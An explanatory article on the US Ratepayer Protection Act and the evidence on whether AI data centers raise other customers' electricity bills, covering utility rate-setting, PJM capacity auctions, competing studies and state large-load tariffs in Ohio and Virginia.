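# The Ratepayer Protection Act: the attempt to make AI companies pay for the power they need

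## How a new data center can change other people's electricity bills

The Ratepayer Protection Act is a bipartisan bill in the US Congress about who should pay for the power plants and lines that utilities build for data centers, the warehouses of computers that train and run AI. It would require state regulators to consider charging very large customers the full added cost of serving them, but the regulators could decline. Representatives Gabe Evans and Kathy Castor introduced it in the House on June 18, 2026, according to the official record, the U.S. Congress' *Ratepayer Protection Act* (2026). A Senate version appeared in July, which is the date people often give for the bill. The House passed it 417 to 3, but on September 30 it fell three votes short of the 60 it needed to advance in the Senate, according to the Associated Press' *Data center bill falls short in Senate as lawmakers take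 final votes* (2026). It has not become law. President Donald Trump did sign a broader energy bill, the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act (BAAJA), on December 3. Geman (2026), in *President Trump signs landmark infrastructure permitting bill*, reports that it contains its own provisions to make data centers pay for grid upgrades.

Both measures respond to the way Americans pay for electricity. A ratepayer is anyone who pays a utility bill, and the price they pay for power depends on what the utility spends to serve all its customers. A new data center can therefore change a neighbor's bill even if the neighbor uses the same amount of power as before.

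### From a utility's costs to a household's price

In the early 1900s, the states gave electric utilities local monopolies. In return, the utilities had to serve everyone in their territory and could charge only what a state regulator approved (Lawson, Parfomak and Offutt, *Data Centers and the Electricity Grid*, 2026). This arrangement still applies to local wires almost everywhere and to power plants in many states.

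*Large-Scale Data Center Integration in Power Systems* (2026) describes how regulators turn a utility's costs into prices in three steps. They start with the revenue requirement, the total that the utility may collect in a year. It covers fuel, wages, repairs, a yearly installment on money already spent on plants and wires, and a permitted profit. They then sort that total by function (generating power, moving it long distances, delivering it locally) and divide it among customer classes such as households, small businesses and factories. Last, they convert each class's share into rates. Households mostly pay a price per kilowatt-hour (kWh), the energy that a 1,000-watt heater uses in an hour, plus a fixed monthly charge. Large customers usually also pay for their highest demand, because the utility has to keep enough equipment ready for it.

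Dividing costs among customer classes takes judgment. When the same high-voltage line serves a suburb and a steel mill, a regulator can split its cost by energy used over the whole year, by use at the hour of peak demand, or by some blend of the two. Factories run all night and households don't, so they prefer different formulas. According to an article from the University of Florida, the utility proposes a split, groups representing industrial and retail customers file their own proposals, and data center companies have the money to hire specialists in cost allocation.

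### Who decides what

The state regulator, usually a public utility commission, controls only part of the total. Under the Federal Power Act of 1935, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) regulates interstate transmission and wholesale power sales, in which a utility buys electricity to resell. Retail rates, the choice of which plants to build, and the job of making sure there are enough plants remain mostly outside federal control, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Electricity* (2026). State commissions also set the profits of investor-owned utilities. City-owned utilities and rural cooperatives mostly answer to local governments or to their own elected boards.

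Much of the country also has a grid operator. PJM, the largest, manages the transmission system for more than 65 million people in all or part of 13 states and Washington, D.C., and runs the auctions in which power plants compete to sell electricity. PJM works under FERC's rules, but the main Texas grid operator does not, because its grid operates separately from neighboring grids.

All of this ends up on one retail bill. FERC sets transmission rates and utilities generally pass them directly on to customers, so local bills will include the cost of a regional line even if the state commission considers it a waste of money. The division between federal and state authority also limits Congress, which helps explain why the Ratepayer Protection Act would require states to consider a standard instead of imposing one itself. That division is still unsettled for customers as large as data centers.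 FERC asserted exclusive federal jurisdiction in its June 2026 orders on connecting them to the transmission system, as described in Troutman Energy Report's *FERC Orders Regional Grid Operators to Justify or Reform Tariff Provisions* (2026).

States also differ in who owns the power plants. In the older model, which is still the norm in the Southeast, one company owns both the plants and the wires. When it builds a plant, the commission reviews the spending and adds it to the revenue requirement, and customers pay it off over decades. Many other states separated generation from the utilities late in the 20th century. Utilities in those states keep the wires and buy power at a price set by an auction among competing generators. A new plant's owner bears the risk that nobody will need it, while customers are exposed to rising power prices. Some places combine the two models. Virginia's largest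 utility, for example, owns plants and also belongs to PJM.

### An invented example

A hypothetical utility has costs of $1 billion a year, sells 10 terawatt-hours (TWh) of electricity a year, or 10 billion kWh, and charges every customer the average cost of 10 cents per kWh. A 300-megawatt (MW) data center then connects and runs at 80 percent of full power all year. It uses 300 MW × 0.8 × 8,760 hours, or about 2.1 TWh, which raises the utility's sales by about a fifth. Whether the price per kWh rises or falls depends on how much the data center adds to the utility's costs.

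| | Total cost per year | Sales | Average price | Paid by the other customers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the data center | $1,000 million | 10 TWh | 10.0 cents | $1,000 million |
| It adds $300 million | $1,300 million | 12.1 TWh | 10.7 cents | $1,074 million |
| It adds $150 million | $1,150 million | 12.1 TWh | 9.5 cents | $950 million |

In the expensive case, the data center pays about $226 million of the $300 million it costs to serve, and other customers cover the remaining $74 million, which is called a cost shift. A household using 10,000 kWh a year would pay about $74 more. In the cheap case, the data center pays about $200 million but costs $150 million to serve, and other customers save the difference of about $50 million.

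Other customers' bills stay the same if the data center adds about $210 million in costs, which is its 2.1 TWh at the old price of 10 cents per kWh. In general, if a utility spends C to sell Q, and a new customer adds a cost of c and sales of q, charging everyone the new average price changes the other customers' combined bill by (cQ − Cq) / (Q + q). Their bill rises exactly when c/q is larger than C/Q, meaning that the new customer's added cost per kWh exceeds the existing average.

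A new data center can lower or raise other customers' bills. Utilities build for the few hours of the year when demand peaks, so much of their equipment sits partly idle the rest of the time. A customer that mainly uses this spare capacity adds little cost and helps pay for the existing equipment. This may have been the usual outcome until recently, since *Have Data Centers Raised Your Electric Bill?* (2026) estimates that data centers modestly lowered average US rates between 2015 and 2024. Once the spare capacity is used up, a new data center can raise bills, because the utility has to build plants at current prices, whereas it bought its old plants at older prices and customers have already paid off part of them.

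Instead of averaging costs across all customers, regulators can put the data center in a class of its own and charge it the whole $300 million, which keeps everyone else at 10 cents. But if they apply the same rule in the cheap case, the data center pays only its incremental cost, about 7 cents, while its neighbors keep paying 10 and get none of the $50 million saving. Households therefore do much better if the rule makes incremental cost the minimum a data center can be charged rather than the price it pays.

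All of this assumes that somebody knows whether the right figure is $300 million or $150 million. Incremental cost is the difference between what the utility spends with the data center and what it would have spent without it, and nobody can observe the second amount. The utility might build a bigger line in 2028 instead of replacing an old one in 2032. It might build a plant larger than the data center needs, because plants come in large sizes, and a new suburb might use the rest. Three data centers might apply at once when the existing grid has room for any two of them. In each case, competent engineers could give quite different estimates, and the people paying them would have a strong interest in the result. Other costs are rising too. The Center on Global Energy Policy's *The Effects of Load Growth on Electricity Prices in the United States* lists storm recovery, grid hardening, volatile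 fuel prices and regulatory mandates. The House Energy and Commerce Committee's *Ratepayer Protection Act Advances from House Committee on Energy and Commerce* describes a standard under which rates recover the "full, incremental cost", but the amount would still be open to dispute.

### Four ways the cost reaches other bills

The easiest costs to trace are for equipment at the site that only the data center uses, such as a substation, transformers and a short stretch of power line. The utility knows what it paid for this equipment, so it can bill the data center directly. Other people pay only if the utility adds the equipment to the costs shared by all customers, or if it agrees to recover the money through later sales and those sales fall short.

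The costs of regional transmission are harder to assign. A load of several hundred megawatts can strain lines far away, and reinforcing those lines usually helps other customers too, so there is a reasonable case for sharing the cost. But a household can then end up paying toward a line that a data center in another state made necessary, and its own state commission has no power to object. On June 18, the day Evans and Castor introduced their bill, FERC ordered PJM to justify its rules or change them. One of its concerns was that costs could shift among transmission customers, according to Akin Gump's *FERC Directs PJM Interconnection to Revise Tariff to Expedite Data Center Development* (2026). Howland (2026), in *FERC fails to shield PJM consumers from data center transmission costs*, reports that consumer advocates from five states complained that the order did not address who pays for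 network upgrades, the reinforcements to the shared grid. BAAJA also concentrates on transmission costs, by having utilities charge data centers more for transmission and use the extra money to lower other customers' charges, as Goggin, Zimmerman and colleagues (2026) describe in *Grid Funding from Data Centers in BAAJA*.

New power plants affect other customers' bills most where the utility owns them. The utility adds a plant's cost to its revenue requirement, and all customer classes share that cost for as long as the plant lasts unless the commission assigns it to the data center. Evans was referring to this cost when he said, in TechRadar's *Families, farmers, and small businesses should not be forced*, that Coloradans should not have to pay for "new power generation driven by these developments." A data center could avoid adding to other customers' bills this way by building a plant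 for its own use, but few have done so yet. According to an analysis cited by Lawson and colleagues, developers intended to use such private supply for 25 percent of planned data center capacity, but only about 2 percent of that private supply was running by mid-2026.

The fourth route is higher wholesale power prices, which can occur without any construction. In a wholesale power auction, the most expensive plant needed to meet demand generally sets the price for every plant that sells. If data centers raise demand faster than companies build plants, more expensive plants have to run, and every buyer pays the higher price on everything it buys. Suppose the invented utility owned no plants and bought its original 10 TWh there. A rise of half a cent per kWh would cost its existing customers $50 million a year, even if the region's data centers had paid for all their own lines and substations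 and none were in the utility's territory. PJM also runs a capacity market, an auction that pays plants in advance to be available when demand peaks. A shortage in that market can also raise payments to old plants along with new ones.

Wholesale prices may well be the biggest of these routes. *Data-center growth impacts household electricity costs more through wholesale prices* (2026) models 371 announced projects in Texas and, in one representative case, attributes 68 percent of the increase in household costs to wholesale prices and 32 percent to transmission charges. Developers may never finish these projects, and Texas has an unusual market, so the exact split is not a reliable guide to Ohio or Virginia. The increase shrank by more than two-fifths when the model allowed new gas plants near the data centers, which suggests that much of the price effect comes from power plants being built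 too slowly or in the wrong place.

A state can therefore divide its costs fairly and still see bills go up. Virginia's legislative analysts came close to this conclusion in 2024. They found, as quoted in E&E News' *What AI data centers do — and don’t do — to electricity prices*, that existing rates "appropriately allocate costs" to the customers responsible, including data centers. But they also warned that growing demand would probably raise costs for all customers, because utilities would need new infrastructure and might have to import power at higher prices. Food & Water Watch's *The “Ratepayer Protection” Act Won’t Protect Us from Data Centers* (2026) objects to the bill on similar grounds, arguing that even if states adopted its standard in full, households would still be exposed to higher fuel and power prices. The group opposes data centers and its writing reflects that, but it seems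 to be right on this point, because a charge for upgrades covers only the upgrades, and lowering market prices requires more supply or less demand.

### When the data center leaves

If a data center closes early or never grows to its planned size, the utility still has to pay for what it built. The part that remains unpaid is called a stranded cost.

In the expensive case, $200 million of the $300 million might be the yearly payment on a new plant and new lines, with the rest going to fuel and other running costs. If the data center shuts after four years, the running costs stop but the $200 million payment continues. If nobody else uses the equipment, the utility has to recover $1,200 million a year from its original sales of 10 TWh. The price rises to 12 cents, and the remaining customers pay $200 million more each year than before the data center opened, nearly three times the cost shift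 while it was operating. This happens even if the data center paid its full $300 million in each of the four years, because a rate that recovers incremental cost protects other customers only while someone is paying it.

The risk is larger with data centers than with most customers because of timing. Grid infrastructure typically takes several years longer to build than a data center, according to Lawson and colleagues, so a utility that wants to be ready has to commit money before its customer's plans are firm. Forecasts don't help much. A 2026 Department of Energy study they cite projects that American data centers will use between 521 and 843 TWh in 2030, and a utility that builds for the upper figure and gets the lower one will own a lot of idle equipment. Several utilities may also be planning for the same data center if its developer has applied in more than one place.

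Utilities can protect their other customers by contract. In March 2026 FERC approved five agreements between Commonwealth Edison, the utility that serves Chicago, and data center developers. Orrick's *FERC Show Cause Orders Signal Broad Reform to Large Load Interconnection Policies* (2026) says such agreements generally require the developer to post financial security, make up any shortfall in the revenue it committed to, and pay a fee if it terminates the agreement. The security is substantial and often covers an initial term of 10 years. Plants and lines commonly last for several decades, so even a contract of that length can leave many years of payments that no data center has committed to cover. Howland's *DOE presses PJM on ratepayer protections from large load costs* (2026) reported in October on a filing in which the Department of Energy argued that continuously tracking which projects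 start up, and which ones developers delay, shrink or cancel, would help to assign the cost of new generation to the customers responsible for it. FERC commissioner Judy Chang warned that agreements negotiated one at a time might not be enough to protect other customers from unjust cost shifts.

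## What the evidence says about data centers and household bills

US electricity customers paid an average of 14.87 cents per kWh in August 2026, 5.1 percent more than a year earlier. Households paid 18.16 cents, up 3.4 percent. These figures come from the *Electricity Monthly Update* (2026) of the Energy Information Administration (EIA), the US government's energy statistics agency. It is much harder to say how much of the increase data centers caused.

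EIA calculates the average price by dividing utilities' revenue by the power they sold, so a hot month can lower the price per kWh even as bills rise, because fixed monthly charges are spread over more kWh. August 2026 was hotter than the previous August in 45 states, and households bought 7.9 percent more power. Together, the increases in price and consumption mean households spent nearly 12 percent more in total than a year before. Fuel does not look like the reason for the higher price, since natural gas prices at the main US trading hub were at their lowest in twelve months, although utilities often pass fuel costs on with a delay.

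*Retail Electricity Price Trends and Drivers* (2026), a Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory (LBNL) data update that runs through 2025, shows that the national average price has changed little over a longer period after inflation. Household rates rose 33 percent from 2019, according to Utility Dive's (2026) report on the update, but the average for all customers was only 3 percent higher than in 2019 after inflation, and 6 percent lower than in 2010. Regional differences are large. After inflation, rates rose more than 6 cents per kWh in California, more than 4 cents in Maine, and more than 2 cents in New York, New Jersey, Maryland and three other northeastern states. One third of households earning less than $50,000 a year spend at least 5 percent of their income on electricity, and a stable national average does little to help them.

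### Capacity prices in PJM

The largest dollar figures in this debate come from PJM's capacity market. For the year that began in June 2024, PJM paid power plants $28.92 a day for each MW they promised to have ready, according to *An Investigation of PJM's Capacity Market* (2026), a report from New Jersey's utility regulator. The price rose about ninefold in the next auction, in July 2024, and has not come back down.

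| Auction held | Year it covers (June to May) | Price per MW-day | Total charges | Monitor's figure for data centers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2024 | 2025/26 | $269.92 in most areas | $14.7 billion | $9.3 billion (63%) |
| July 2025 | 2026/27 | $329.17 | $16.1 billion | $7.3 billion (45%) |
| December 2025 | 2027/28 | $333.44 | $16.4 billion | $6.5 billion (40%) |
| July 2026 | 2028/29 | $325 | $16.4 billion | $6.3 billion (38%) |

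The prices come from the reports PJM publishes after each auction. The earliest used here is the *2025/26 Base Residual Auction Report* (2024). The last column comes from Monitoring Analytics, the independent firm that watches PJM's markets for abuse and bad design. Its president, Joseph Bowring, told Utility Dive that data centers accounted for $29.4 billion, or 46 percent, of the $63.6 billion in charges from all four auctions.

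These prices reach customers after a delay. The first high price took effect in June 2025, and the latest won't until June 2028. For a household that draws 2 kilowatts when regional demand peaks, the share of capacity costs would be about $21 a year at the price that took effect in June 2024 and about $240 at the one that took effect in June 2026. Actual bills vary a good deal. PJM cautions that $16.4 billion is not the total cost to customers, because some utilities own their plants and others buy capacity under private contracts, according to Power Magazine's *PJM's 2028/2029 Capacity Auction Falls Short of Reliability Standard*.

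Prices would have gone higher without a cap that PJM agreed on with Pennsylvania's governor, Josh Shapiro. According to the monitor, the cap saved customers $3.2 billion in the July 2025 auction and $9.9 billion in the December auction. It was due to expire after that, and Utility Dive reported that the monitor expected the effect of data centers to increase sharply once it did. But FERC also approved a cap for the July 2026 auction, and PJM (2026) announced that the price had reached it.

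Even at those prices, PJM bought too little capacity to meet its reliability requirement, falling short by 6,517 MW in December 2025 and 6,831 MW in July 2026. PJM's *2027/2028 BRA Reserve Target Shortfall Report* attributes the first gap to an "unprecedented surge in data center load" combined with "global supply chain friction". PJM therefore treats the shortfall as partly a supply problem. In July 2025, PJM (2025) counted more than 46,000 MW of projects that it had approved but developers had not built, many of them because of permits, parts or changing economics.

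### Rerunning an auction without data centers

The monitor gets its figures by rerunning the auction on a computer. It keeps the power plants' actual offers, removes data centers from the peak demand forecast, and calculates the price that would have cleared the market. It then subtracts the rerun's total charges from the actual total. Monitoring Analytics' *Market Monitor Report* (2026) gives the resulting increase for each delivery year.

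Monitoring Analytics uses the same technique for many other questions. Its *Analysis of the 2025/2026 RPM Base Residual Auction Part B* (2024) is the second in a series of what-if runs on the July 2024 auction. The series did not cover data centers until the seventh report, Part G.

A hypothetical auction shows why the estimates are so large. Suppose a region needs 1,000 MW, including 50 MW for data centers. Plants offer 950 MW at $150 per MW per day or less, and the last 50 MW is available only at $300 or more. Every plant receives the clearing price, so at $300 the region pays $300,000 a day. Without the data centers, the price falls to $150 and the total to $142,500. The rerun would therefore attribute the $157,500 difference, more than half of the original total, to data centers, which make up 5 percent of demand.

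The data centers pay $15,000 of that themselves, for their own 50 MW, and other customers pay the remaining $142,500. Likewise, the monitor's $6.3 billion for July 2026 is the increase in everybody's charges, including the data centers', so it is somewhat larger than the cost shift to other customers. The $7.3 billion for the July 2025 auction is 45 percent of the total, but an 82 percent increase over what customers would have paid without data centers.

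The monitor's share isn't definitive, partly because the last 50 MW could be attributed to other causes as well as data centers. If a cheap 50 MW plant had closed the year before, a rerun with the plant put back would show that its closure cost $150,000 a day. Together with the $157,500 for data centers, that would explain more than 100 percent of the bill. Both calculations are correct, but each gives the effect of removing one cause while leaving the other in place, so it is somewhat unclear what "responsible" means. *Understanding the Drivers of Rising Electricity Rates* (2026), by the energy consultancy E3, instead breaks down the change in price between two successive auctions. It counts load growth, mainly from data centers, as one of several interacting drivers.

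The rerun also assumes that power plant owners would have made the same offers if there had been no data centers. This is reasonable over a year or two but probably not over five, because low prices encourage owners to close old plants and developers to cancel new ones, which would have pushed the price back up.

A third difficulty is that the auctions buy capacity for forecast demand. Of the $6.5 billion that the monitor attributed to data centers in the December 2025 auction, about $6.2 billion was for data centers that did not exist yet, according to Utility Dive. Customers will have to pay that money whether or not the data centers are built. The monitor would prefer to make new data centers bring their own new generation, which it says would limit or eliminate the effect of the uncertain forecast on other customers, according to the American Public Power Association, the trade group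 for publicly owned utilities. PJM has disputed some of the monitor's work on the July 2024 auction, but its formal reply (PJM 2024) answered the first set of reruns and came before the one on data centers.

The price cap distorts the result in the opposite direction. Once the price reaches the cap, extra demand leads to a shortage instead of a higher price. The monitor's percentage has fallen in every auction, from 63 to 38, but this doesn't show that data centers matter less than they did. By the monitor's figures, the December 2025 auction would have cost $26.3 billion without the cap and about $9.9 billion without data centers, so their uncapped effect would have been roughly $16 billion instead of $6.5 billion.

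### Why prices rose less in many growing states

Researchers at Berkeley Lab and the Brattle Group, a consultancy, studied what customers actually paid in each state, and their results seem to show the opposite. Between 2019 and 2024, prices tended to rise less in states where demand grew than in states where it did not. *The Role of Load Growth in Electricity Price Trends* (Hledik, 2026), a Brattle presentation based on that research, shows that the national average price rose roughly in line with inflation.

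Spare capacity is the likely explanation, but the pattern is a correlation, and California shows how it can mislead. Rates there rose nearly 40 percent from 2021 to 2024, largely because of wildfires. High rates encourage people to install solar panels, and California homes and businesses have about 20.5 gigawatts of them. Utilities therefore sell less power and have to recover their costs from fewer kWh, which raises rates further. California's falling sales and rising prices are thus weak evidence about data centers. Developers also prefer states with cheap power, which would produce the same correlation even if data centers had no effect on bills.

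Still, the research rules out data centers as a simple explanation for the national rise in rates. Charles River Associates' *Retail rate trends in the US* (2026) found that, with one exception, data centers had not triggered retail rate increases, and that the increases did not match the timing and location of data center construction. In the Northeast and California, rising operating expenses were the main cause. Rhodium Group's *Caught in the Current* (2026) points to volatile natural gas prices and much higher spending on local distribution between 2021 and 2025.

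E3 found that the largest rate increases came with falling load, and it notes that Berkeley Lab reached similar results except in the PJM region. PJM is also the region with the capacity shortage, which is probably related to the different result there.

*Have Data Centers Raised Your Electric Bill?*, a paper from the utility research institute EPRI and the climate software company Watershed, offers a theory that helps to explain the exception. It argues that new demand probably cost less to serve than the existing average nearly everywhere in the past, but the argument assumes that companies can freely build new capacity. The paper lists current obstacles to building, including backlogged orders for gas turbines, scarce transformers, tariffs on solar panels, and stalled federal approvals for wind and solar projects. Without new plants, more demand directly raises auction prices like PJM's.

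This is why the effects of a decade of growth with spare capacity are a poor guide to what happens when capacity is short. If the shortages are temporary, the authors suggest avoiding the increase by either delaying new connections or charging data centers the inflated cost of expanding the grid. Data centers could also use less power during the few hours when the grid is short. EPRI (2026) describes demonstrations of this but presents the technology as still needing tests.

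### Separating data centers from everything else

Developers choose where to build data centers, so a study has to account for that choice to isolate the data centers' effect on prices. *Have Data Centers Raised Your Electric Bill?* does this by using the 1947 plan for the interstate highways as what economists call an instrumental variable. Data centers tend to follow fiber-optic cables, which tend to follow highways, and the 1947 planners presumably did not choose routes with 2024 electricity prices in mind. If states with more planned highway got more data centers and then had lower prices, after allowing for population and economic output, data centers are a plausible cause.

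Using state data from 2015 to 2024, the study estimates that a 10 percent increase in data center capacity lowered household electricity prices by about 0.4 percent, and that data center growth since 2019 cut the average household's rate by 6 percent. Effects on commercial and industrial prices were smaller, which is some evidence against the idea that households were subsidizing big customers.

The direction of this result is more believable than its size. The 95 percent confidence interval for the same 10 percent increase runs from a fall of 0.14 percent to a fall of 1.2 percent. Using only the years from 2019 to 2024 halves the estimated effect, so the 6 percent may be nearer 3. A simple comparison within states finds almost no effect. Because the highway plan never changes, the method cannot compare a state with its own past and has to rely on controls for region, population and output.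 A large state has more highway and might have cheaper power for an unrelated reason. The study also finds no effect on price changes from one year to the next. The study's explanation is that the savings arrive slowly, but a skeptic could conclude that there are none.

*Who Pays for Growth?* (Meeks, Pless and colleagues, 2026) reaches the opposite conclusion. It links the arrival of data centers between 2010 and 2024 to the prices, investments and regulatory decisions of individual utilities. In the October revision, a data center's arrival raises average rates by 2.7 percent and household rates by 2.1 percent. At the August 2026 price, 2.1 percent is about $38 a year for a household that uses 10,000 kWh.

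Their other results suggest how this happens. Utilities invest more after a data center arrives, and regulators let them earn a profit on a larger stock of equipment. The increase averages 5.6 percent for investor-owned utilities and is larger in states that have separated power plants from utilities. It is smaller where the existing grid is used more fully, which fits the idea that spare capacity protects other customers.

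Other studies of the same question don't settle it:

- Garcia-Appendini, Mihet and Feher (2025), in *Is AI Trained on Public Money?*, used data from 2010 to 2023 and found no detectable effect on local retail prices. Their design also relies on differences in how attractive places are to data centers. They warn that larger shocks than those in their data could have effects.
- Alvarez, Argente and colleagues (2026), in *Data Centers and Local Economies in the Age of AI*, compared counties using national trends and each county's earlier exposure to them. They found that data centers increased electricity prices, but only later on, whereas the effects of construction were stronger at first.
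- A working paper from Georgia Tech found a small average increase after the first data center arrived in a subset of counties, according to E3, which thinks the question needs more work before anyone applies the answer to today's much larger clusters.

The study *Don't Blame the Data Centers* looks at a narrower price, the local wholesale price of power. It compares points on California's grid before and after data centers begin operating there, using similar points without data centers as a control. In the year after a location's first data center opened, congestion on the lines raised that price by $2.30 per megawatt-hour, or 0.23 cents per kWh. The average increase across all openings was $1.45 per megawatt-hour. These increases are small next to a Californian's bill, but lasting congestion can eventually justify a new long-distance line costing billions of dollars.

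### Virginia since the legislature's audit

Virginia should be the best test, because data centers use more than 20 percent of its electricity. Its rates rose at about the national pace through 2024. In December 2024, analysts at the state's Joint Legislative Audit and Review Commission (JLARC) judged its division of costs appropriate. *Data Centers Make Easy Targets for Rising Energy Bills*, from the free-market think tank AEI, argues that this finding undercuts the claim that data centers have been shifting their costs onto ordinary ratepayers.

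This seems right about the rates JLARC examined, but it doesn't show that data centers had no effect on bills or would have none later. JLARC warned of higher costs to come, and the first of PJM's high capacity prices took effect six months after JLARC's report. In February 2026, revenue per kWh was up 26.3 percent from a year earlier in Virginia, 21.9 percent in Ohio and 19.5 percent in Pennsylvania, compared with 9 percent nationally, according to EIA figures in Facilities Dive (2026). PJM serves all or part of each of these states.

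The timing is consistent with an effect from capacity prices, since February 2025 came before they jumped and February 2026 came after. But a comparison of two winter months also reflects differences in weather and fuel costs, and Virginia's largest utility owns many of its own plants, which should shield its customers from part of the capacity price. In the August comparison, where both months came after the jump, the biggest increases were in Hawaii, Georgia and Washington, D.C., and Georgia is not in PJM. Determining how much of that 26.3 percent is due to data centers would require a breakdown of Virginia's rates.

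The only evidence about future bills comes from models. *Data-center growth impacts household electricity costs more through wholesale prices* models the announced Texas projects, which would add 38.9 gigawatts of demand by 2030 and raise household costs by 1.64 cents per kWh in the representative case. Letting developers put new gas plants near the data centers cuts the increase to 0.92 cents. Leaving data centers out when dividing up transmission costs raises it to 1.87 cents. In this model, where new supply gets built matters about three times as much as whether data centers share transmission costs.

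### Which findings actually conflict

*Have Data Centers Raised Your Electric Bill?* and *Who Pays for Growth?* conflict. Both estimate the effect on American retail rates over largely the same years, but one finds a decrease and the other an increase. The gap may be narrower than it looks, because state averages could hide increases at particular utilities, and the arrival of a data center is not the same event as a rise in a state's total capacity. Still, the same data center can't have both raised and lowered a household's rates. The research also conflicts on timing. The EPRI and Watershed researchers think savings build up slowly, while Alvarez and colleagues find that price increases emerge slowly. Meeks and colleagues study rates at the utility level, which is closer to how regulators set them. That is a reason to lean toward a small increase, though not a strong one.

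The findings of the PJM monitor and Berkeley Lab can both be true because they measure different things. Berkeley Lab compared whole retail bills across the country from 2019 to 2024, while the monitor measures one part of the bill in one region from June 2025 onward. Rates can fall in Iowa because a data center helps pay for an underused line, and rise in PJM's region because it has run out of spare power plants. Similarly, JLARC examined how Virginia divided its costs among customers, while the capacity auctions affect how large those costs are.

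Timing matters most when using this evidence to judge the Ratepayer Protection Act. *Have Data Centers Raised Your Electric Bill?*, *Who Pays for Growth?* and *Is AI Trained on Public Money?* all stop in 2024 or earlier, before PJM's customers began paying the new capacity prices. In the years these papers cover, data centers probably had a modest effect on the average household's bill, whether they raised or lowered it. The evidence that they have raised other customers' bills is much stronger for PJM since June 2025, even if the monitor's 46 percent is too precise for a figure that depends on how blame is assigned.

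## State rules that came before the federal bill

When Evans and Castor introduced their bill in June 2026, most states were already changing how utilities charge data centers. Their main tool was the large-load tariff, a utility's published list of prices and terms for customers as big as a data center. State regulators approved 14 of these tariffs from 2018 to 2024 and another 29 in 2025 (Lindemann and Haynes, 2026, *U.S. Data Center Gold Rush Drives Surge in New Utility Tariffs*).

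The Smart Electric Power Alliance's *What is a Large-Load Tariff?* lists 104 tariffs and service rules in 37 states as of June 30, 2026. That includes proposals still awaiting approval, so the number of states with rules in force may be lower. Three months earlier, the same database had 77 entries, of which regulators had approved 51. *House passes ratepayer protection bill to limit data center cost shifts* (Howland, 2026) reports that analysts at ClearView Energy Partners expected the federal bill, which exempts states that have already acted, to "largely reinforce" the trend toward such rules.

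### The parts of a large-load tariff

The size threshold determines which customers the tariff covers. It ranged from 0.3 to 150 MW in 55 tariffs that Berkeley Lab and Brattle reviewed in 2026, according to the American Public Power Association. Before 2025 nearly all utilities set it at 25 MW or lower, but about two-thirds of the tariffs approved in 2025 set it between 50 and 150 MW. A high threshold exempts ordinary factories, but it might let a developer avoid the tariff by building three 40 MW sites instead of a single large site. Some utilities therefore add up a customer's demand across all its sites, according to Utility Dive's *Large-load tariffs increasingly rely on upfront payments, exit fees, ramp schedules* (2026).

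The minimum monthly payment covers the risk that a data center uses much less power than it ordered. Under an ordinary charge for peak demand, a half-empty data center would pay for about half of what the utility built for it. With a minimum, the customer pays for at least a fixed share of its contracted demand, even if it uses less. In a survey reported by EUCI, a training company for the power industry, the average minimum was 80 percent.

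A longer contract keeps the minimum payment in place for longer, so the customer commits to covering more of the equipment's cost. The median minimum contract term was five years in tariffs proposed before 2025 and has been 12 years in those proposed since. One Entergy Louisiana rate has a minimum term of five years, while El Paso Electric has proposed 20. Many contracts also include a ramp, a period of a few years in which the data center makes a lower minimum payment while it builds up to its full demand.

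A customer that breaks its contract owes an exit fee, which averaged five years of minimum bills in the EUCI survey. But a bankrupt developer won't pay it, so utilities also ask for collateral, usually cash or a letter of credit (a bank's promise to pay if the customer doesn't). The collateral averaged seven years of minimum bills in the same survey.

All of these terms deal with data centers that shrink, leave or fail. A separate customer class deals with the risk that regulators charge a data center too little, which remains even if it runs at full power for decades. If data centers share a class with steel mills and hospitals, the commission sets one price from their combined costs, and nobody can easily see what the data centers cost to serve. A separate class lets the commission calculate that cost and set a price to match. Some newer tariffs also have a "hold harmless" provision, under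 which the customer makes up any shortfall between what it has paid and what it cost to serve. This provision comes closest to the incremental-cost standard in the federal bill.

The number of tariffs shows little about how strong they are. The think tank RMI reviewed about 65 approved or proposed tariffs in late 2025 and found that only about a third required minimum payments over a set number of years and roughly half had exit fees, according to St. John's *How states are trying to keep AI data centers off your power bill*. Berkeley Lab and Brattle found minimum billing in more than two-thirds of their smaller sample. The gap probably comes from different samples and definitions, but both reviews found that some states have a large-load tariff that lacks basic protections.

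### Ohio and Virginia

AEP Ohio, the state's largest utility, stopped connecting new data centers in central Ohio in March 2023 because it had more requests than it could handle. It owns wires but not power plants, so it mainly worried about building transmission lines for data centers that might never arrive. In May 2024 it asked the state's utility commission for a special tariff. Two rival settlements followed that October. Amazon, Google, Microsoft, the Data Center Coalition, a manufacturers' group and several power suppliers signed one. AEP Ohio, the commission's staff, Walmart and the Ohio Consumers' Counsel, the state's consumer advocate, signed the other. The commission adopted the second settlement on July 9, 2025 and ordered AEP Ohio to lift its moratorium (PUCO 2025). The Consumers' Counsel contends in *Data Centers in Ohio* (2026) that the technology companies' version would have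 shifted more costs onto households.

Virginia's order came four months later and covers Dominion Energy, which owns power plants as well as wires. The Virginia terms below are from the State Corporation Commission's *Final Order* (2025), and the Ohio terms are mostly from the law firm Vorys and Utility Dive.

| | AEP Ohio | Dominion's GS-5 class in Virginia |
|---|---|---|
| Decision | July 9, 2025 | November 25, 2025, in effect from January 1, 2027 |
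| Customers | New data centers above 25 MW | Any customer of 25 MW or more with a load factor of at least 75% |
| Minimum payment | Up to 85% of contracted demand | 85% for transmission and local wires, 60% for generation |
| Contract | Ramp of up to 4 years, then at least 8 years | 14 years, including a ramp of up to 4 years |
| Collateral | Higher for companies without strong credit and ample cash | $1.5 million per MW, less up to 70% for good credit |
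| Exit fee | Three years of minimum charges | All remaining minimum charges |

Load factor is a customer's average use divided by its peak use. Data centers run around the clock, so a 75 percent threshold covers most of them without naming them. Ohio's tariff does name data centers, and the Ohio Manufacturers' Association's *PUCO Approves Data Center Tariff, Opens Door to Discriminatory Tariffs* (2025) objects that this is discriminatory and lacks sufficient evidence. Berkeley Lab and Brattle found that rules based on customer type were the only common feature being used less often, partly because regulators want rates that don't discriminate.

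AEP Ohio's new tariff requires large data centers to pay for at least 85 percent of their demand, the capacity the utility has to keep ready, up from a minimum of 65 percent in the previous tariff. The company and some news reports incorrectly describe the rule as applying to expected energy. Smaller data centers have a lower minimum. While a data center is ramping up, its payments are based on 50 percent of its contracted load in the first year, then 65, 80 and 90 percent, according to Data Center Frontier's *Ohio Sets New Precedent*.

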